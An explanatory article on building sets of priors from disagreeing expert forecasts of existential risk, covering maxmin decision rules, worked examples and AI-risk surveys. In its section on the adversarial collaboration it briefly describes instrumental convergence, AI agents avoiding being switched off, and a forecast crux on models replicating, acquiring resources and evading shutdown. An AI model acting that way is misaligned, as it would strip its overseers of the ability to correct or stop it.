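# Constructing sets of priors for existential risk from expert disagreement

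## What a set of priors is and how it enters a decision

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Researchers who study its possible causes, such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pandemics, have no series of past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so they rely on the judgments of specialists and experienced forecasters, which often differ widely. Standard decision theory requires a single probability, so a decision maker has to pick one expert, average the judgments or choose her own number. Some decision rules for severe uncertainty require only a set of priors, which contains every probability assignment that the decision maker considers admissible before seeing new evidence. The theory behind these rules is well developed, but it contains much less guidance on how to construct the set.

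### Credence, ambiguity and the two bounds

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Orthodox Bayesians hold that a rational person has an exact credence in every claim she considers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives an example of why this can seem too demanding. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.75 to more than four degrees of global warming by 2080 would struggle to explain why she did not choose 0.75001.

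Economists use the word ambiguity for uncertainty about which probability is right, as opposed to chance with known odds. The standard example goes back to Daniel Ellsberg's work of 1961. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, present it with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds only black and red balls, but in an undisclosed proportion. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn has the chosen colour. The typical subject does not mind which colour she bets on, but for either colour she would rather bet on urn A. No single probability fits these preferences, because they imply that she gives both black and red from urn B a probability below one half, and the two probabilities must add up to one.

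A set of priors does fit her preferences. Suppose she considers every proportion of black balls in urn B from 40% to 60%, and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff in that range. Each bet on urn B is then worth $40 to her, while each bet on urn A is worth $50. If she considers every proportion from 0% to 100%, the bets on urn B are worth nothing to her, and she still prefers the bets on urn A.

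The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (Cozman, 2013) uses these definitions and calls the set a "credal set", as statisticians often do. In the narrower of the two sets above, black from urn B has lower probability 40% and upper probability 60%. *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) follows the statistician Peter Walley in interpreting these probabilities as prices. A lower probability of 40% means that a person would pay up to 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens. An upper probability of 60% means that she would sell such a ticket for more than 60 cents. Between the two prices she neither buys nor sells, whereas a person with an exact credence has one price for both.

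### Maxmin expected utility

The rule that the urn example relies on is maxmin expected utility. Let *f* be an option, which leads to some outcome in each possible state of the world, let *u* measure how good the outcomes are, and let *C* be the set of priors. The value of the option is

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where E_P is the expectation under the probability assignment *P*. The rule is to choose the option with the highest V.

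In a 1989 paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when this formula reproduces them for some utility function and some closed, convex set *C*. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.) Most of the axioms are familiar from expected utility theory, such as that preferences are complete and transitive, but two are special to this theory. The first, certainty-independence, requires that a person who prefers *f* to *g* still prefers *f* after a lottery has mixed both with the same sure outcome. Ordinary expected utility theory has a stronger version, which requires the same for mixing with any option. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken it because an uncertain option may hedge one of the two but not the other. The second, uncertainty aversion, is that randomising between two equally good options is never worse than choosing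 either. This is appealing in the case of urn B, where tossing a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or red gives a chance of winning of exactly one half, whatever the urn holds.

An example from Troffaes shows that maxmin can select an option that is not the best under any probability in the set. A coin has a probability of heads somewhere between 28% and 70%. The first option pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, the second pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, the third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a safe option pays 2.35 either way. (Two further options in his example never come close to winning.) Expected payoff changes in a straight line with the probability of heads, so the minimum falls at one end of the range. The minima are 1.12, 1.20, 2.28 and 2.35, so maxmin selects the safe option. But some other option has a higher expected payoff at every probability in the range.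 The second option is best if the probability of heads is below 40%, the first if it is above two thirds, and the third in between.

### Belief, evidence or preference

In the theorem, an observer who knew enough of a person's choices could infer the set *C* from them, and only one set would fit. Someone who wants to build a set from a survey of experts and then use it to choose has to go in the opposite direction, and the theorem doesn't explain how. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler, 2010) states that *C* comes from preferences and need not match any set of probabilities that the decision maker has been given or has in mind.

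*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring 2009) argues that inferring a person's beliefs from *C* is unsafe, because the set may overstate or understate the ambiguity in those beliefs. The urns illustrate the second possibility. One person might consider only proportions from 40% to 60% and value each bet at the worst of them. Another might think any proportion possible, and give weight 0.6 to the worst expected payoff and 0.4 to the best. The second person values a bet on black at 0.6 × $0 + 0.4 × $100 = $40, as the first does, and the two agree on every other bet on that urn despite their very different beliefs.

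So a set that is meant to come before the choice has to represent something other than preference. It could represent evidence, as Elkin (2021) proposes in *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*. If two equally reliable medical experts have credences of 0.3 and 0.9 that a treatment works, averaging them to 0.6 hides how far apart they are and makes the evidence seem to favour the treatment when it does not. Elkin would have the decision maker adopt both numbers, arguing that her state of belief should reflect only the information she has. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, also start from information, but they distinguish it from the set that goes into the formula. In their model, a person receives a set of probabilities from outside and selects from it the set she acts on. How much she selects depends on her attitude to imprecision.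 They add in a footnote that they have no theory of where the information comes from.

Nehring himself takes the set to represent a person's beliefs. It contains the probability assignments that she regards as reasonable and between which she has suspended judgment. He warns against equating this set with all the assignments the data permit, since hunches and common sense usually rule out many of those. He also holds that suspending judgment between two assignments requires serious doubt, and that a lack of definite evidence is not enough to justify it.

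For existential risks, Nehring's reading seems more usable. Hard evidence about an event without precedent excludes very little, so a set containing every probability compatible with it might run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A maxmin chooser with such a set would pay for almost any protective measure. Expert judgments are already beliefs, and they can narrow the range in a way that data alone cannot. But nobody can derive the set mechanically from a survey. Even Gilboa and colleagues concede that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, like the choice of a significance level in statistics. Nehring also admits that people find it hard to identify their own range of reasonable beliefs by introspection, and that a set must either include or exclude a belief even though reasonableness is a matter of degree.

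Even if the decision maker has a set of beliefs, using that same set in the maxmin formula requires a further assumption. Gilboa and colleagues propose one called Caution, under which she prefers a sure outcome to an uncertain option unless the uncertain option is at least as good according to every belief in the set. Together with their other axioms, Caution makes the set in the formula identical to her set of beliefs. They call the assumption demanding, but without it the set in the formula may be smaller.

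### Example 1: a protective measure

A catastrophe with loss *L* has probability *p*. A protective measure costs *c* and cuts that probability by a fraction *r*, to (1 − r)p. The expected loss is pL without the measure and c + (1 − r)pL with it. A decision maker with one probability should therefore act if

p > p* = c/(rL).

The action threshold is p*. With a cost of 1, a loss of 1,000 and a cut of one tenth, p* = 1/(0.1 × 1,000) = 1%, and it stays at 1% from here on.

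The maxmin formula assumes that the probabilities of the states do not depend on the option chosen, but the measure changes the probability of the catastrophe. The formula can still be applied by splitting the states into three: a catastrophe that the measure would prevent (probability rp), a catastrophe that it would not prevent (probability (1 − r)p), and no catastrophe. The expected losses are the same as before.

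Now let *p* range over a set with lower probability *a* and upper probability *b*. Both expected losses rise with *p*, so both are highest at *b*. Under maxmin, the decision maker therefore compares bL with c + (1 − r)bL and acts if b > p*, regardless of the lower probability *a*.

With a set from 0.1% to 5%, the worst expected loss is 50 without the measure and 1 + 45 = 46 with it, so she acts. She would do the same if the set began at one in a million. With a set from 0.1% to 0.8%, the worst expected losses are 8 and 8.2, and she does not act. In decisions of this shape, any number of sceptics may join the survey without affecting the outcome, and one alarmed expert whose estimate lies above 1% can reverse it. (Under a unanimity rule, which requires every member of the set to favour the measure, only the lower probability would count.)

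Nehring disagrees with the common criticism that the maxmin rule is extremely pessimistic, because a maxmin chooser's belief is still the whole set of priors, not its worst member. He objects instead that a choice is not robust when it rests entirely on a single one-sided assessment, as the choice in Example 1 seems to.

One version of the model by Gajdos and colleagues is milder, because it shrinks the set towards its centre before taking the minimum. For an interval from 0.2% to 1.6%, the centre is the midpoint, 0.9%. Under plain maxmin, the decision maker adopts the measure, since 1.6% exceeds 1%. If she keeps only a tenth of the distance from the midpoint to each end, the upper probability falls to 0.97%, which is below 1%, and she declines. The lower probability matters again because it helps to fix the midpoint.

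Nehring objects that the centre depends on how one describes the possibilities. Under complete ignorance, the centre gives catastrophe a probability of one half if the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but two thirds if one lists two kinds of catastrophe separately.

### Example 2: a delay with risks on both sides

Suppose a government can release a new technology now or delay it. The technology carries a catastrophic risk, *p*, which a delay would halve, perhaps by giving developers time for safety work. Releasing it now would halve another catastrophic risk, *q*, and a delay would forgo this benefit. Assume that both catastrophes have the same loss *L* and that the losses add up. As a fraction of *L*, the expected loss is p + q/2 for release now and p/2 + q for delay. If the government assigns a single probability to each risk, delay is better whenever *p* exceeds *q*.

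Suppose expert A puts *p* at 6% and *q* at 1%, while expert B puts *p* at 4% and *q* at 5%. The last column of the table combines the higher estimate of each risk.

| | Expert A (p = 6%, q = 1%) | Expert B (p = 4%, q = 5%) | Both high (p = 6%, q = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 6.5% | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| Delay | 4% | 7% | 8% |

If the set contains the two experts' pairs and all weighted averages of them (their convex hull), the worst expected loss is 6.5% for release and 7% for delay, so maxmin favours release. If an analyst instead records only the intervals, 4% to 6% for *p* and 1% to 5% for *q*, and allows every combination, the set also includes the pair in the last column, which neither expert believes. The worst expected loss is then 8.5% for release and 8% for delay, so maxmin favours delay.

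The lower probabilities can also affect the decision. If expert A raises her estimate of *q* from 1% to 3%, both upper probabilities stay the same. With only the experts' own pairs in the set, the worst expected loss of release rises to 7.5% while that of delay stays at 7%, so the decision changes to delay. With every combination in the set, the decision is delay both before and after the change.

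The difficulty grows if the losses do not add up, as with extinction, which can happen only once. The decision maker then also needs the probability that both catastrophes would occur, and separate intervals do not determine this even when the experts regard the two events as independent. Cozman considers two events, each with a probability between 40% and 50%. If they are independent in the ordinary sense under every extreme member of the joint set, the probability that either both happen or neither does is between 50% and 52%. Under a weaker notion of independence, which requires only that learning about one event leaves the interval for the other unchanged, the range is about 45% to 56%.

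### The steps of the construction

To build a set of priors for a real risk, an analyst must first fix the event and the date, so that the experts are all estimating the same thing. She then decides whose judgments may set the limits, and whether to admit only the experts' own assignments, every weighted average of them, or some narrower combination. She may trim extreme answers or give more weight to people with a good record. Some experts give a range instead of a number, others give only a word such as "unlikely", and in some fields she can also use competing models. If an estimate is the product of several steps, she has to carry the uncertainty of each step through to the final result, and when new evidence arrives she has to revise the whole set. Only then can she apply a decision rule and check whether making any of these choices differently would have changed her decision.

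## Fixing the event, the date and the question before comparing estimates

Published estimates of the danger from AI run from 0.0001% to 70%. Some of this range is disagreement, but some of it arises because people were estimating different events, over different periods, with different assumptions about what governments would do. An analyst who puts the raw numbers into one set of priors treats all of these differences as ambiguity.

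### The surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts. According to Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, the participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would forecast. They defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

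The organisers left engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. They asked about engineered and natural pathogens in a separate survey afterwards. Hadshar adds the superforecasters' two medians for a global catastrophe, 0.8% and 1%, to get 1.8% for all pandemics. Because this is a sum of medians, it may not match any forecaster's view. The all-cause figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* come from a separate question.

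AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys researchers who have published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers from autumn 2023. The project collected responses for the next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that about 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and that the median answer to the general question about extinction rose from 5% to 10%.

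Three more recent surveys complete the table. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave estimates before a summit on the subject. From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

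| Survey | Respondents | Event | Period and condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters; AI experts | Global catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 2.13%; 12% |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters; AI experts | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38%; 3% |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | Global catastrophe from engineered pathogens; natural pathogens | By 2100 | 0.8%; 1% |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from engineered pathogens; natural pathogens | By 2100 | 0.01%; 0.0018% |
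| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters; experts | Global catastrophe from any cause | By 2100 | 9%; 20% |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters; experts | Extinction from any cause | By 2100 | 1%; 6% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No date | 5% (middle half of answers 19 points wide) |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No date | 10% (middle half from 1% to 25%) |
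| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from AI with dangerous capabilities | Five years, no new safeguards | 21.5% (mean) |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) |
| LEAP Wave 9, 2026 | AI experts | Global catastrophe from AI | By 2100, if AI progress is slow; rapid | 2%; 10% |
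| LEAP Wave 9, 2026 | AI experts | Global catastrophe from any cause | By 2100, if AI progress is rapid | 15% |

The quartiles for December 2024, which come from a post by the commentator Hanania, show how far apart the individual researchers are, which is the information needed to construct a set of priors. Saeri and colleagues report a mean of 21.5% with a confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, but that interval measures how precisely the sample estimates the average. It would shrink with more respondents even if they disagreed just as much.

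### Extinction, disempowerment and mass death

Estimates are higher for less severe events. The median LEAP expert gives a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. For a global catastrophe from AI by the same date, the median is 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The event behind the Delphi study's 21.5% is more like the one given 62%, because a million deaths is far short of the 800 million or so that a global catastrophe requires, and a loss of $100 billion need not involve any deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that the harms they grouped as "catastrophic" may not be equally bad. Their 24 probabilities also cannot be added up, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

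AI Impacts asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace explains in its *FAQ* that she chose the broad wording to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity's story, even if some people survived. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the estimated probability is for extinction. She thinks extinction's share may be low, since some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments.

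Disempowerment and global catastrophe overlap, but neither includes the other. Humans could live comfortably under AI systems that they can never again control, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

The event also has to match the loss in the decision. In Example 1, a loss of 1,000 gave an action threshold of 1%. Suppose that this is the loss from extinction, and that a typical global catastrophe causes a loss of 100. A measure with the same price and the same proportional effect then has a threshold of 1/(0.1 × 100) = 10%. The superforecasters' medians are below the threshold in both cases (0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for global catastrophe), while the AI experts' medians are above it (3% and 12%). But an analyst who compares the superforecasters'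 2.13% for global catastrophe with the 1% threshold for extinction will wrongly conclude that their forecast supports the measure.

### Different periods

Hadshar gives the XPT medians for AI at three dates:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
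| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

At each date, the AI experts are more worried than the superforecasters. But the superforecasters' 2.13% by 2100 is about six times the AI experts' 0.35% by 2030, so an analyst who compared those two figures without noticing the different dates would wrongly conclude that the superforecasters are more worried.

Converting between periods by assuming the same risk *h* in every year, so that the probability over *n* years is 1 − (1 − h)^n, can greatly overstate the risk in the early years. The AI experts' 12% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 gives a yearly risk of about 0.16%. This implies 4.5% by 2050, close to their actual median of 5%, but 1.3% by 2030, nearly four times their actual median. For the superforecasters, the method gives 0.22% by 2030, more than twenty times their actual median. Forecasters who expect dangerous systems to take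 years to develop will put little of the risk in the early years. If a measure protects only until 2030 and has a threshold of 1%, the AI experts' converted figure meets the threshold and their actual figure does not.

Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey were asked a question with no date. In 2023, a separate group answered the same question with "within the next 100 years" added. The median was 5% in both groups, and the mean was 14.4% with the limit and 16.2% without it. The missing date therefore makes little difference if the target is a century away, but neither version shows how much of the risk falls before 2050.

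Estimates from interviews and social media are harder to use. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The body of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "within the next decade", but the summary at the top gives it as "this decade", which leaves only about four years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% for extinction, without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

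### Estimates that depend on the pace of AI

The LEAP medians of 2% and 10% by 2100 are answers from one panel to two hypothetical questions. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. To get an unconditional probability, one has to weight the answers by the probability of each scenario. If *w* is the probability of rapid progress, and progress is otherwise slow, then

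p = 10% × w + 2% × (1 − w) = 2% + 8% × w.

A person who gives both answers and puts *w* at a quarter has an unconditional probability of 4%. If she considers any *w* from a quarter to a half reasonable, her range is 4% to 6%. A range from 2% to 10% would mean that she has no idea how fast AI will progress. Strictly, the calculation applies only to one person's answers, because the expert with the median answer for slow progress may not be the one with the median answer for rapid progress.

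In a survey after the tournament, the XPT organisers also asked conditional questions. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%. It rose to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or transform the world comparably) arrives by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. But the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, is about human extinction in general, so part of the increase could come from forecasters including nuclear war or other risks.

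### Forecasts that already count on protection

In the formula for the action threshold, *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the protective measure, but forecasters usually estimate the probability given whatever they expect governments and companies to do about the danger. Some XPT teams gave successful regulation as a reason for low estimates. In LEAP, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. One of Hanania's readers objects that if forecasters are calm because they expect regulation, their calm is not a valid argument that regulation is unnecessary.

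Suppose a forecaster gives probability *q* to the adoption of a measure that would cut the risk by a fraction *r*, and that adoption does not depend on how large the risk is. If her overall forecast is *p*, the probability without the measure is

p₀ = p/(1 − qr).

The measure in Example 1 cuts the risk by a tenth. If a forecaster is certain that the government will adopt it and gives a forecast of 0.95%, her no-action probability is 0.95%/0.9 = 1.06%. A government that compares her 0.95% with the threshold of 1% will decline the measure, even though her forecast assumed it would be adopted. The correction is larger for stronger measures. If she sees a 50% chance of regulation that would cut the risk by 60%, a forecast of 0.8% implies a no-action probability of 0.8%/0.7 = 1.14%.

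A government's no-action forecast should leave out only the measure it is considering. If other countries will regulate AI whatever this government does, the forecast should include their regulation. Saeri and colleagues asked for estimates on the assumption that organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further AI-specific safeguards. This is the clearest no-action baseline in the table, but it may be too pessimistic for a single government because it also rules out new safeguards by everyone else. In a second scenario, with pragmatic safeguards, five risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe above 10%, compared with 18 under existing practices.

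Williams's 70% is likewise conditional on no regulation. Someone who thinks effective regulation is very likely could accept that estimate and still give a much lower overall forecast, so the two forecasters need not disagree.

### Wording and response format

Differences in the event, the date or the condition can be stated exactly, but the effects of wording are harder to correct for. AI Impacts tested these effects by randomly assigning survey respondents to different wordings. In 2023, one group estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and another estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction. Yet the second group gave higher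 estimates, with a median of 10% compared with 5%, and a mean of 19.4% compared with 16.2%. The difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is more likely that the more specific wording brought a particular danger to mind.

Respondents also divided 100% among possible long-run effects of AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans. That assumption should, if anything, raise the probability of disaster. But the mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was only 9%, and the median was again 5%. Perhaps having to leave room for the good outcomes lowered the high answers.

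The largest effect comes from a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues describe as an extreme case. College graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A reduction of exactly six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

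In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that AI researchers who say 5% mean something so small. Someone who thought the risk was 0.0001% but felt she should enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%. Many researchers gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers were sincere and the 5% answers were not. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI, and so have had time to compare it with other risks, give similar or somewhat higher numbers. She also notes that, to her knowledge, nobody has repeated the experiment, and that even a robust effect would not show which format gives better answers.

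These points make it hard to believe that the true median is one in 20 million, but they do not exclude a smaller effect. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee of the institute guesses that the format influenced the XPT participants less than the public, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replies that the effect on the public was six orders of magnitude, so a smaller effect could still be a factor of a thousand. Another reader thinks that the examples may have lowered the answers more than the "1 in X" format did. The experiment changed both together, so it cannot separate their effects.

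For a set of priors, the format matters most at the lower end. Grace suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for small fractions of a percent. Replacing them with those fractions would hardly change the median or the mean, but it could greatly change the lower probability. That could reverse a decision under a unanimity rule, but not the maxmin decision in Example 1, unless the high answers were inflated too.

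When two surveys differ in several ways at once, it can be impossible to compare their results meaningfully. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a public event at Harvard, whose organisers adapted the AI Impacts question for their audience. They added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of asking for a number. The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range, while the median AI researcher in 2023 had answered 5%. The audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the surveys were more than two years apart, so we cannot calculate how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

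### Aligning the estimates

The analyst should first write down the question the decision requires, such as "What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 if this government does not adopt the measure and everyone else acts as they otherwise would?" She should then note each estimate's event, cause, period and condition, the protective action it assumes, and the form in which people answered. She should also note whether the number is one person's answer or a summary of many.

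When an estimate concerns a different event, date or question from the target, the analyst can convert it if the same person has supplied the missing quantity. For example, someone who has estimated the risk under slow progress and under rapid progress can also say how likely rapid progress is, which lets the analyst calculate an overall probability. If someone has given probabilities for 2030 and 2100, their probability for 2050 must lie between the two, since the probability cannot fall as the period grows. If the missing quantity has to come from elsewhere, the analyst should try a range of values for it and keep the resulting range of probabilities.

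Sometimes an estimate for one event gives only a bound on the probability of another. The probability of extinction cannot exceed the probability of extinction or disempowerment over the same period. So a safety leader who gives 25% to the broader event gives at most 25% to extinction, but might give it 24% or 0.1%. Entering her in the set as an interval from 0% to 25% would be a mistake, because maxmin would then use the 25% as if it were her estimate for extinction. The inequality is useful when the target is the broader event. If the target is extinction or disempowerment from AI by 2100, an XPT expert who gives 3% to extinction from AI by that date must give at least 3% to the target, which is already above a threshold of 1%.

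Two numbers should not enter the same set in any of these cases:

- They concern different events or periods, and no conversion is available.
- They are one person's answers under different conditions, such as slow and rapid progress, with no weights for the conditions.
- One of them assumes the protective measure and the other does not. These belong on opposite sides of the comparison between acting and not acting.

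A difference in response format is less clear-cut, because both numbers may be sincere answers to the right question. The analyst can build the set of priors with and without the doubtful answers and see whether the decision changes.

Only two medians in the table, 0.38% and 3%, directly answer the question of extinction from AI by 2100, and even these may assume some protective action. Mistakenly including the safety leaders' 25% would make the upper probability about eight times as high. With a threshold of 1%, the maxmin decision is to act either way, but with a threshold of 5%, it is to act only if the 25% is included. Leaving the safety leaders out could also make the upper probability too low, since many of them may well put extinction above 3%. The analyst should therefore ask them the target question.

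Much disagreement remains even when estimates answer the same question about the same event and date. XPT superforecasters and AI experts answered identical questions after months of discussion, and their medians for extinction still differ by a factor of eight. Different groups of experts also disagree. The median AI expert in the XPT gave an unconditional probability of 12% for a global catastrophe from AI by 2100, which is higher than the 10% that the median LEAP expert gives even if progress is rapid.

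## Choosing whose judgments set the limits

In Example 1, a maxmin chooser adopts the measure if even one person in the survey puts the risk above 1%. Whoever chooses the participants may therefore determine the decision before anyone has given an estimate.

### Four rules for admission

An analyst could use only the judgments of domain experts, people chosen for their knowledge of the hazard. They understand the technology, much of which outsiders have to take on trust. Someone who has never grown cells in a laboratory can hardly judge how much skill it takes to make a virus. But no profession covers every step leading to a catastrophe. Whether an AI system could kill everyone depends on weapons, robots and governments as well as on machine learning.

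Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, and their methods help them combine different kinds of evidence. They may also have less at stake. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's work argues that they lose little by admitting that a risk is 2% rather than 0.1%, while AI safety researchers, if they are right, are among the most important people in history. However, the superforecasters' record comes from short-term questions, which stayed open for an average of 214 days in one large comparison with other forecasters.

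The best argument for including both groups is that they probably make different mistakes, and that a set of priors is meant to represent unresolved disagreements. Under maxmin, however, the lower estimates can affect the outcome only in decisions with risks on both sides, like Example 2.

A fourth rule is to admit anyone whose published argument survives criticism, whatever their credentials. It suits a government that has to justify itself to its citizens. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that policymakers who act on a probability must be able to explain it to the public. The fourth rule can also let in views that neither profession would produce. But it requires critics to agree on what refutes an argument, and an argument usually gives better support for raising or lowering a probability than for a specific value.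 For example, good reasons to think that AI is hard to control are compatible with an existential risk of either 5% or 50%.

The group labels are also a poor guide to individual views. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the AI experts in the XPT put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, below the superforecasters' median. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more.

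### The adversarial collaboration

The choice between these rules depends partly on why the groups disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues investigated this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Twenty-two people took part from April to May 2023. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%. The organisers began recruiting the concerned group from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

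Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition included extinction and any collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants debated in an online forum and in fortnightly one-to-one calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The organisers also asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI risk.

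| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Persuasion explains little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error.

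The sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing every human is very hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. They also expected people to notice the dangers and respond. The concerned participants answered that survival also requires many things to go right. They thought progress was fast, nobody knew how to make an advanced AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and competition would make companies careless. Several relied on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

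The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still far apart, at 1% and 32%.

The group also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. They selected a few dozen to forecast from about 250 ideas, nearly all with an answer due by 2030. The best one for reducing disagreement was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

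Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair of opponents for whom it had the median effect, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR finds these abilities, Blake would rise to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they would disagree more than before. If it does not, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%. Using a compromise between the pair's forecasts, a 22% chance of a positive finding, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%. (They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. A plain weighted average of the two gaps is about 21.7 points.)

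Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from concerned people lowering their estimates if nothing alarming happens by 2030. Yael's 19.4% would still be far above an action threshold of 1%.

### Information or starting assumptions

If the groups' estimates differ because one group knows something the other doesn't, an analyst should let them share it and record only the estimates they give afterwards, since uninformed estimates don't belong in the set. If the groups have the same information but start from different assumptions, averaging their estimates would hide real ambiguity.

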